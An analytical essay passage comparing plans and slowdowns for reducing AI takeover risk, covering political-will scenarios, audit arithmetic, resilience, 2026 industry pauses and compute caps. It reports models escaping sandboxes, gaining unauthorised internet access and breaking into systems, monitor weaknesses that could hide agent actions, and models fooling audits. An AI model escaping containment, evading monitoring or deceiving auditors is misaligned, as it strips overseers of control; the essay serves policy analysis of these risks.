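The halt is better than the slowdown if the deal is very stable, but worse if it is fragile. The comparison also depends on how difficult alignment is. If 11 years of research left a 30% risk instead of 15%, the halt would be clearly better at an annual collapse rate of 2% and about as good as the slowdown at 5%. Supporters of the two plans can therefore accept the same reasoning and disagree only about how stable the deal is and how difficult alignment is. In every row, the total risk is still far above 1%.

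### How much time political will buys

Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of *AI 2040*, had earlier ranked responses by how seriously governments and companies take the danger. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) treats misaligned AI as the route to harm, and the main resource as time for safety work before AIs take over the job of making their successors safe.

- Plan A requires strong international cooperation and provides about ten years.
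- In Plan B, the American government secures a lead of one to three years.
- In Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands the work to AIs quickly and perhaps clumsily.
- Plan D is for a company that barely cares, where a small team makes do with a limited share of the computers.
- Plan E describes the situation when even that team is missing.

He puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgements, and no formula connects a number of years with a level of risk. Each estimate also reflects the other conditions likely to accompany that plan, so switching plans would not necessarily change a government's risk by the full 68 points. A government willing to wait ten years has probably also seen clear warnings, hired better staff and protected its laboratories, so it might do better than a reckless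 one even with the same amount of time.

The AI Futures Project uses the same letters but changed some of the plans. Its Plan B, for example, involves sabotaging China's AI programme. The table gives Lifland's estimates, as Hamamoto reports them. The chance of takeover is calculated from the chance of avoiding it.

| Plan | What happens | Risk of takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
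| A | Verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | America sabotages China's programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | America regulates its own companies | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. This is reasonable, since many errors in the figures could change whether a plan counts as sufficient without changing how the plans rank. Greenblatt, Larsen and Kokotajlo helped write the same scenario and have read the same evidence, but their estimates vary widely. For Plan C, Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at about 20%, while Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70%.

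Estimates of takeover risk also depend on how a plan is defined. Individual estimates for the 2026 version of Plan A run from 19% to 30%. If that range includes Greenblatt's, he puts the risk at at least 19% under that version and 7% under another. The two versions differ in how well governments carry out the plan and when they start, which is a good reason to specify the version when quoting either figure.

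The main objection to Plans C and D is that small, rushed teams working for a few months would miss the hidden failures that Kokotajlo describes. Greenblatt doesn't present C and D as good plans, but they are useful advice for people who can't get a better plan, such as a safety team in a company whose leaders and government both want to race.

### Building carefully without stopping

Amodei thinks the right practices can make the risks very small while development continues. On this model, a dangerous AI would result from mistakes in training or from misuse, and developers can find and correct both. The model also requires the leading companies and the American government to cooperate, and outsiders to test the AI systems. The legal speed limit he proposed in November moved him closer to Plan A, although he still allows far less time than Plan A does.

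The Anthropic Alignment Science blog describes how a company might try to produce an aligned model without having solved alignment. Developers audit the model at several stages, using many methods in parallel. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the last part of training as far as necessary and try again with what they have learned. They repeat this until the model appears aligned. If they keep failing in the same way, they change their plans and try to explain why alignment seems out of reach.

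A simple calculation shows what this process depends on. Let $a$ be the chance that one attempt produces an aligned model and $d$ the chance that the audits detect a misaligned one. If aligned models always pass and developers retry until something does, the chance that the accepted model is misaligned is

$$\frac{(1-a)(1-d)}{a+(1-a)(1-d)}$$

The table assumes that the audits catch 90% of misaligned models.

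| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that the accepted model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 47% |

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, because every new attempt is also another chance for a misaligned model to pass the audits. The same careful process therefore comes close to a 1% target if alignment is easy but fails 47% of the time if it is hard. If audits caught 99% of misaligned models, that 47% would fall to about 8%. Developers who understand why an attempt failed can also make the next one more likely to succeed. But using ten audit methods is not much better than using one if a model that knows it is being examined can fool all ten.

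Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that AI companies have no real plan for what happens next. He asks how far their plans amount to letting their own AIs take over the world for good reasons. Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks people should keep control, with AI's help. Mowshowitz says this would require capping the pace of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do so. Mowshowitz considers every alternative to a handover worse, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

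His objection also applies to Plan A. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, people would give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, while presidents and voters would still make ordinary policy. Plan A delays the handover by a decade and sets stricter conditions for it. Anyone who thinks people should never give up such powers has a reason to prefer a halt, regardless of how likely an AI takeover is estimated to be.

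### Resilience and adaptation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. A laboratory may invent a new method in a month, but companies then have to build products from it, and hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganize their work around those products. These slower steps give people time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm mainly from accidents, misuse and unequal power, and they doubt that a superintelligence will suddenly escape human control.

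Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage from AI whatever its cause. For example, defenders can use AI to find and fix software faults before criminals use it to find them. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because society would then be more fragile if one of them failed. This model doesn't require a grand agreement between states. If it is right, a ten-year slowdown would be excessive, because it would delay useful technology to prevent an unlikely disaster.

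Jamie Bernardi and colleagues proposed a related approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controlling who can develop a given capability becomes harder as more companies learn to produce it, so society also has to reduce the harm that the capability does once it has spread. They divide the measures into three kinds, which correspond to the three factors in

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{harmful use}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{use}) \times \text{damage}$$

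For example, criminals may imitate a manager's voice to order a bank transfer. Heavier penalties make them less likely to try, a rule that staff must call back before paying makes them less likely to succeed, and insurance reduces the damage. If each measure halves the factor it affects, the expected harm falls by seven-eighths.

The third factor is useless against human extinction, because nobody would be left to repair the damage. Resilience therefore works best against harms that a society can survive and has time to learn from. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on development. Such controls can give society time to adapt. If defences against a new capability take three years to build and the capability becomes cheap within two, delaying its spread by one year closes the gap.

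The strongest challenge to the normal-technology view is that AI companies can be the first to adopt their own models, and slow adoption by hospitals and courts does little to hold back a company that uses its models to do research. Kokotajlo complains that these companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they automated them last. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that faster research still has to pass through experiments, factories and customers before it changes much. That is a good answer about economic growth but a weaker one about AIs that act without permission, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July didn't need its managers to adopt them.

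### A fair chance without a plan

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that the world has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with little further effort, because alignment might turn out to be fairly easy or early AIs might be safe enough to help with their successors. He therefore prefers the term "playbook" to "plan". A playbook is a collection of useful moves that each improve the odds, such as alignment research, common safety standards, better security and careful AI projects. He reserves "plan" for situations where failure is almost certain by default and success requires achieving several unlikely goals.

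This claim is only about the baseline. A fair chance of success could mean 50%, and a response that leaves a 50% chance of failure is inadequate by every limit on risk discussed above except Bostrom's 97%. Karnofsky's view is more useful for deciding what to do next. If no single measure is necessary, people can work on whichever measures they are good at without waiting for a treaty. On MIRI's model, most of those measures would make little difference without a halt.

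Karnofsky's hope that early AIs will help could also fail even if those AIs are aligned. They might speed up the development of more powerful AI much more than they speed up alignment research or help people cooperate and make wise decisions. Safety work would then fall behind even though it was progressing faster than before.

### Plans with many conditions

Plan A can fail in a great many places. It needs at least the following.

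1. The American government decides to act in time.
2. China agrees.
3. Inspectors can tell whether both sides comply.
4. No hidden project catches up.
5. The deal lasts until about 2040.
6. Researchers solve alignment by then.
7. Regulators can tell whether they have.
8. Nobody uses the AIs to seize power.

Each condition may sound likely. But if each has a 90% chance and they are independent, all eight hold with a probability of

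$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%$$

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, has criticised Google's safety plan for depending on many things going right. Technical measures also cover only some of what has to go right. Popa, Jain and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, identify four areas of risk from AGI: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They concentrate on technical approaches to the first two. Even if those approaches succeeded completely, a sufficient response would still have to address mistakes and structural risks.

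Defenders of such plans can reply that the conditions are not independent. If China agreed to the deal because it feared superintelligence, it would also be less likely to run a hidden project. The calculation should therefore use each condition's probability given that the earlier ones hold, which may be well above 90%. If all we know is that each of the eight conditions has a 90% chance of holding, the probability that all of them hold could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. It is 20% if no two conditions ever fail together, and 90% if they always fail together.

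Conditions can also have backups. If inspectors miss a violation, for example, an employee may report it. If each of eight conditions is met 90% of the time on the first attempt, and a backup works in 70% of the remaining cases, then each is met 97% of the time and all eight together 78% of the time. A critic who counts conditions should therefore check which are necessary, and a defender should name backups that wouldn't fail for the same reason as the original.

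A failed plan doesn't always lead to catastrophe either. If Plan A's conditions have a 43% chance of holding, and the world otherwise falls back on a race it has a 50% chance of surviving, its overall chance of survival is about 72%. This is why Kokotajlo can recommend a plan he thinks will probably never happen. Sceptics can apply the same arithmetic to the danger, because a takeover also depends on several conditions. Someone has to build a capable enough AI, the AI has to be misaligned, its developers have to miss the misalignment, and everyone else has to fail to stop it.

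Counting conditions carelessly favours vague plans over detailed ones. "Companies will develop AI responsibly" sounds like a single condition, but it contains many of the eight above. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends *scenario scrutiny*, in which advocates write a detailed and plausible story of their proposal succeeding. They discover conditions they had overlooked at the points where they struggle to continue the story.

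### What divides the models

| Model | Route to harm | What must happen | Time needed | Who must cooperate | Assumption that carries most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Misaligned superintelligence, or a few people who control it | Verified slowdown and open research | About 10 years | The US and China, then most countries | Expert-level AIs can help solve alignment before the deal ends |
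| Halt | Misaligned superintelligence | Stop training larger models and dangerous research | Over a decade, perhaps several | The US and China, then most countries | The halt lasts as long as it has to |
| Greenblatt's Plans A to E | Misaligned AI | The best safety work that political will allows | From 10 years to almost none | From several states to one small team | More time greatly reduces the risk |
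| Careful development | Training mistakes and misuse | Audits, security and outside testing | Weeks to months per model | Leading companies and the US | Audits detect misalignment |
| Resilience | Accidents, misuse and unequal power | Defences throughout society | Decades, alongside AI's spread | Many institutions, without a central agreement | Harm grows gradually and is survivable |
| Karnofsky's playbook | Misaligned AI | Many separate improvements | No fixed amount | Whoever is willing | The odds are fair to begin with |

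Three beliefs account for most of these differences. The first is about how hard alignment is. In the audit example, changing this belief alone moved the risk from 1% to 47%, and it probably explains much of the gap between Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Developers could narrow the disagreement by training a model with a hidden flaw and asking an independent team to find it. This would measure $d$, at least for flaws that people know how to create. It wouldn't show how well the same team would do against a model smarter than its members.

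People also disagree about how sudden progress will be. If AI improves over decades, society can learn from small accidents, and resilience may be enough. If it goes from automating research to superintelligence in about a year, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan D, most institutions won't have time to learn from even one accident. Evidence on this question should come sooner, because companies can measure how much AI speeds up their own research. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic supports the view that progress will be sudden. But that estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and the hardest parts of research may delay the rest.

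The third belief is about whether states can cooperate. Someone who thinks alignment is hard and progress will be sudden, but doesn't believe America and China will make a deal, will find no sufficient response on the list. For that person, Greenblatt's Plans B to D are the best anyone can do in time, like evacuating the valley below the dam. The talks the two governments agreed to in September are weak evidence of cooperation because they set no limits. An agreement to let each other's inspectors into even one data centre would be much stronger evidence.

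These beliefs also determine which mistakes are worst. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right and governments follow Plan A, the world loses some years of progress and gains surveillance powers it didn't need. If MIRI is right and governments rely on resilience, they can't undo the mistake. This favours caution, as it did for the dikes, but only if a slowdown doesn't create a comparable danger, such as a war over compliance or a government that uses its new powers to stay in office.

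The six models largely agree that someone outside the AI companies must be able to find out what the most capable systems can do and what they have done. Inspectors need this information to verify a slowdown or a halt, outside testers need it to check a company's audits, and banks and hospitals need it to know which attacks to prepare for. A response that didn't give outsiders this information would be hard to defend as sufficient under any of the models.

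## Judging proposed and actual slowdowns of AI

Delay doesn't make an AI safer. It gives people time for work that might, such as alignment research, better security and defences against attack. Let $W$ be the protective work that remains before the risk is within the target, and $T$ the time until dangerous AI would arrive without a slowdown. If people do this work at a rate $r$ until then and at a rate $q$ during a delay $D$, the delay is long enough when

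$$rT + qD \ge W \quad\Rightarrow\quad D \ge \frac{W - rT}{q}$$

Suppose the remaining work would take today's researchers 60 months, and dangerous AI is 24 months away. At their present pace, they need a 36-month delay to finish in time. If companies double the number of researchers during the delay, 18 months is enough. If the slowdown takes away AI tools that the researchers rely on and halves their speed, they need 72 months.

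### Whether a short delay helps

Two people can agree on the length of a delay and still disagree about its value, because they expect the risk to fall in different ways.

Suppose the risk is 20%, and every two years of research cuts it in half. A two-month delay lowers the risk to 18.9%, and any further delay lowers it a little more. Reaching a target of 1% takes a delay of 8.6 years.

Suppose instead that the risk stays at 20% until researchers have one essential tool, such as a reliable way to check whether an AI smarter than them is honest. If dangerous AI is due five years before they will have that tool, two extra months would not reduce the risk.

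In practice nobody knows when such a tool will be ready. If it is equally likely to arrive at any point in the ten years after the danger is due, a two-month delay has a 1.7% chance of letting the tool arrive before the danger, and lowers the risk by about 0.3 percentage points. That is less than a third of the reduction in the first case.

A short delay is therefore worth something on either view, but it falls far short of the target on both. A two-month delay would cut a 20% risk to 1% only if research halved the risk every two weeks. The views differ more about strategy. If risk falls steadily during the research, people can take small delays wherever they can get them, but if it falls only once the research is finished, they should save their money and political goodwill for a delay long enough to finish it.

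### From the 2023 letter to the end of 2026

The best-known request for a pause came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. No major laboratory did so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the following month that the company was not training GPT-5, so even full compliance might have interrupted little at the leading laboratory.

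In a July 2026 letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked their government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes this as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. Preparing doesn't directly slow AI development, but it shortens the time a government would need to impose a slowdown later.

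Amodei went further on 12 September, asking for an extra year or two in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, but added that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that this was an essay, not an agreement. How long the limit lasted would depend on how fast monitoring improves.

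By then two companies had also slowed some of their own work. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, the company stopped *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on models intended for deployment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August.

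The next pause was broader but shorter. In September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped most internal use of them. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic's delay applies to *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved the start from November to January and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. It has also adopted a 14-day *waiting period* after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making future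 models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency lengthen that period substantially.

| Date | Measure | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause in training models beyond GPT-4 | At least 6 months | Never adopted |
| July 2026 | Preparation for a slowdown | None stated | Requested |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | Over |
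| September 2026 | Amodei's request for more time | 1 to 2 years | Requested |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's pause in training and internal use | 11 days | Over |
| November 2026 | Pachocki's common limit on capability | Until monitoring improves | Proposed |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's delay in pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Due to end in January |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days per model | Adopted as an experiment |
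| November 2026 | Legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days per model | Proposed |

The table omits delays in releasing finished models, because a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it to build the next one. Releases have continued anyway. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6.2 on 17 November, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) found no general halt at either company.

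A short pause can still be adequate for a limited task. OpenAI used its 11-day pause to have AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found unknown flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and the company repaired the flaws they had exploited. Afterwards it said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may remain. In October METR and the research organisation Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).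 The pause clearly improved OpenAI's containment, but so far only the company has judged whether the containment is good enough.

### How much time the measures gain

The length of a pause is a poor guide to the delay it causes. On 1 December, Lifland published estimates for two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The estimates come from the AI Futures Project's computer model, which projects how fast AI will improve as AIs do more of the research.

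| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. That is only 5% to 7% of the delay's length, because Anthropic continues the rest of its research. Its staff can improve their methods and existing models until January, then start pretraining with what they have learned.

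A waiting period gains more time because it applies again to every new model. Suppose each new model takes eight months of work at today's speed, and each doubles the speed of research once researchers are allowed to use it. The table shows the month each model is finished under a waiting period of two and a half months and under a permanent ban on using the new models for research.

| Model | No waiting period | 2.5 months | Permanent ban |
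|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 12 | 13.25 | 16 |
| Third | 14 | 16.5 | 24 |
| Fourth | 15 | 18.5 | 32 |

During each waiting period, researchers work at half the speed that the newest model would allow. The delay is 1.25 months for the second model and 3.5 months for the fourth, which is why Lifland's later milestone moves more than his earlier one.

The last column shows that there is a limit to how much time a waiting period can gain. It can remove the acceleration that comes from new models, but people keep working with the AI they already have. In this example, even a permanent ban delays the fourth model by only 17 months. The limit is lower if AI contributes less to progress, and the evidence on how much it contributes is mixed. METR attributed much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. Exame reports that Pachocki thinks OpenAI's acceleration in 2026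 came mainly from long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent from automation. If he is right and the pattern persists, waiting periods would gain less time than Lifland expects.

His estimates are also generous in assuming that the 60-to-90-day period begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thinks an enforceable rule would take four to six years, because after Congress passes a law, an agency still needs money, staff and 12 to 24 months to write the rules. If AI automated its own research before then, the law would come too late to help. Congress could shorten this delay by writing the waiting period into the statute, and companies can adopt one without a law, as Anthropic has.

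Lifland describes the uncertainty as high, and his figures are medians of wide distributions, so a measure has only about an even chance of gaining at least the stated time. Even Häggström's separate estimate, which is far higher than Lifland's figures for Anthropic's own steps, puts the gain from one of the company's commitments at just under three months.

### Comparing the time gained with the time required

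Plan A needs about ten years, and a halt needs more than a decade. Among those who ask for a definite delay to superintelligence as a whole, Amodei asks for the least, a year or two. The table compares each measure with one extra year and with ten. For OpenAI, it assumes that each day of the company's two general pauses delayed its models by a day.

| Measure | Time gained | Share of one year | Share of ten years |
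|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | 2 to 4 weeks | 4–8% | 0.4–0.8% |
| OpenAI's two pauses | At most 25 days | At most 7% | At most 0.7% |
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 2 to 5 months | 17–42% | 2–4% |
| A six-month pause that everyone joins | At most 6 months | At most 50% | At most 5% |
| Amodei's extra year or two | 1 to 2 years | All of it | 10–20% |
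| Plan A | About 10 years | All of it | All of it |

Plan A's model and the case for a halt both imply that everything above the last row is inadequate. An error in the estimates would change this only if Lifland's highest figure for the legal waiting period were 24 times too low, which is implausible.

The result is less expected on Amodei's model, where his company's own steps gain a small fraction of the time he asked for in September and the legal waiting period gains less than half of the shorter of his two figures. Adding OpenAI's pauses and the delay in pretraining to the upper estimate for the legal period brings the total to only about six months. Amodei can reply that an agency could lengthen the waiting period, and that he also wants the government to be able to block training runs that present an unacceptable risk. That power could add a great deal of time if the government used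 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's model of resilience doesn't require a delay, so on their view a short one isn't a failure. It isn't a success either, because keeping a model out of research for two weeks doesn't repair a hospital's software. If AI is a normal technology, a slowdown also postpones its benefits, as readers of Astral Codex Ten point out, but a three-day delay does very little harm.

On every model, the current slowdowns are insufficient by themselves. But more delay is needed only if alignment is so hard, or progress so sudden, that time is the limiting factor. Amodei accepts the case for a delay of a year or two, and Lifland for a much longer one.

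### If China keeps going

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that it would give China the lead. Amodei himself writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. By his estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so a waiting period that delays them by two to five months would leave America in front, but an extra year or two might not. His request may therefore depend on slowing China as well, and his September plan included both talks with China and strict export controls.

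Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, mainly because a country that catches up with the frontier can't necessarily push it much further. If so, America can delay for longer than the gap in months without being overtaken.

Lifland reverses the usual order by pausing before negotiating. He would pause American research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead. This limits the loss if China refuses, but longer talks would use up more of the lead.

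Readers of the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* disagreed about whether a deal is possible. One commenter complained that the objection simply assumes arms control is impossible, even for a threat to everyone's existence. Another asked how likely a moratorium was when the leaders of the United States, Israel, China and Russia all spoke of AI as a strategic necessity. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes a position between them. Its author is fairly pessimistic, but thinks political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and points to precedents for effort on the necessary scale.

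The objection therefore limits how long one country should slow down alone. It is a weak reason to reject delays shorter than that country's lead, and it supports an international agreement at least as much as it supports racing.

### The jump when a pause ends

When a pause ends, companies could use all the computers and methods they had accumulated at once, and skip the intermediate models that people might have learned from.

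The danger grows with the length of the pause. If the computing power available for a single training run quadruples each year, the first run after a six-week pause could be about 17% larger than one at the start of the pause. After a two-year pause, it could be 16 times as large. The objection is therefore trivial for Anthropic's delay but serious for the long pauses that Lifland wants.

Governments could reduce the jump by ending the pause in stages. If they allowed the largest permitted training run to double every six months, developers would pass through the same sizes as before, but two years later. Better methods would still make models of each size more capable than they would have been without the pause, so the limit might have to rise more slowly. A staged ending also requires rules that stay in force after the pause, when companies will be most impatient. A waiting period causes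 less of a jump, because each model has its own end date and the delayed work is not all released at once.

### Slowing down alone

A company that slows down alone delays the frontier by no more than its lead over the next company, however expensive the pause is. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* imagines a case in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and discovers that it can no longer argue that its models are safe. Its own policy then requires it to delay until it has a strong argument again or has used up its lead. The company loses perhaps 2 billion dollars of market value a day, or about 120 billion over the two months, and would be under enormous pressure to choose the cheapest repairs.

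OpenAI has complained of the same problem on a smaller scale. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, the company says its September pause hurt its competitive position and asks for shared standards so that cautious laboratories aren't at a disadvantage. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that Altman had already discussed a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, though agreement with competitors may be difficult.

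Even if one company slows down alone, the slowdown can be worthwhile if others follow. If Anthropic's experiment raises the chance of a legal waiting period by five percentage points, that increase is worth an expected delay of 5 to 8 days, by Lifland's estimate for white-collar work. This is longer than the delay that results directly from postponing pretraining by six weeks. Lifland also values the experiment as practice in a technique that governments may need later.

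Amodei says such practices can spread through hiring. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. But a practice can weaken as it spreads. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully provided it, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

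### Commercial motives

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats Anthropic's announcement as marketing. The company went public on 19 November and announced the delay eleven days later, although its prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. Two of its new models came out on schedule ten days before the listing. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

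A delay is just as long when its motive is selfish. If Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January to please investors, dangerous capabilities still arrive two or three days later. The motive matters because it gives the company a reason to exaggerate, and outsiders have no independent record of the original date. Pretraining might have slipped anyway, since AI companies also slow down for ordinary reasons. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power. If Anthropic would have started in January regardless, the decision to delay gained no time.

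Tech Trenches nevertheless argues that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Better evidence would be easy to produce. Anthropic could give its training schedule to the outside evaluators in advance and let them publish the planned and actual dates. The evaluators could also check how the company applies the 14-day rule's exemption for work on alignment, security and safety. The exemption is sensible, since it gives safety researchers a two-week start with each new model, but the company decides which projects qualify.

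### Whether stopping is infeasible and undesirable

Amodei rejects any stop or pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are the danger from authoritarian states, the great benefits of AI, and his belief that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The danger from authoritarian states counts against a pause by America alone, but not against one that China joins. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, his objection is only political, and he could support negotiations for a pause even if he expected them to fail. If he would not, his case rests on AI's benefits and his confidence in safety.

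Any pause would delay AI's benefits, and whether that is reason enough to avoid one depends on how much risk the pause would remove. Lifland disputes the confidence that AI can be built safely. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to help them. If he is right, an extra year or two would not be enough to finish the work.

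Even if a longer delay were infeasible, that wouldn't show that Amodei is right either, because a shorter delay can be the best option available and still be inadequate, like evacuating the valley below the dam.

His promise to stop is more useful for judging adequacy, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Anthropic would notice that it could no longer build AI safely. By then it would have a model worth a lot of money and competitors close behind. Anthropic could make the promise easier to rely on by publishing in advance which findings would make it stop, and by letting outside evaluators decide whether those findings have been made.

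## Judging limits on training runs

A limit on training runs restricts which models a company may build, unlike a waiting period, which restricts what it may do with a finished model. European and American laws already refer to the size of training runs but don't limit it.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and mainly require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents. None of these laws limits how much compute a company may use for training if it fulfils these duties.

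*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a threshold of this kind as an "initial filter" for finding models that may pose a high risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) points out that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet observed in existing ones. Lawmakers therefore need a filter that works before anyone has tested the model. Critics should judge the European threshold by whether it catches the models that need scrutiny and whether anyone acts on the reports. The fact that companies train above it does not by itself make it inadequate.

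### Thresholds that forbid

A *compute cap* forbids training runs above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set a cap. The lowest cap is 10^24 FLOP, and the two highest are 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times larger.

The lowest limits come from a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets these limits, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit of computing power.

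| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any other training with more than 10^22 FLOP | Reported in advance and approved by American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only at a declared and monitored site |

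The treaty would therefore forbid training runs a tenth of the size at which the EU's extra duties begin. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could still use those models. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes around a week on sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rules by accident.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit operations, which can be counted in advance. They chose a low cap partly to allow for better methods.

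### How better methods erode a cap

Suppose better methods divide the computation needed for a given capability by $g$ each year. After $t$ years, a run at the cap $C$ is then worth

$$C \times g^{t}$$

of today's computation. To keep the permitted capability constant, regulators would have to lower the cap to $C/g^t$. The table starts from a cap of 10^26 FLOP and looks three years ahead.

| Yearly gain in efficiency ($g$) | What a run at the old cap is worth | Cap that holds capability constant |
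|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

If a legislature passed a cap of 10^26 and left it unchanged for three years, it would allow capability to grow as much as if it had raised the cap 27-fold (if $g$ is 3) or 216-fold (if $g$ is 6). Leaving a reporting threshold unchanged does less harm, because the leading companies will keep exceeding it as long as they train ever larger models, although it will miss more and more of the companies behind them.

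CNAS, an American think tank, estimated in 2024 that efficiency doubled every eight to nine months, which makes $g$ about 2.5 to 2.8. Scher and colleagues use 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues whose uncertainty range was about 1.8 to 5.3. Some forecasters now assume a value close to 10.

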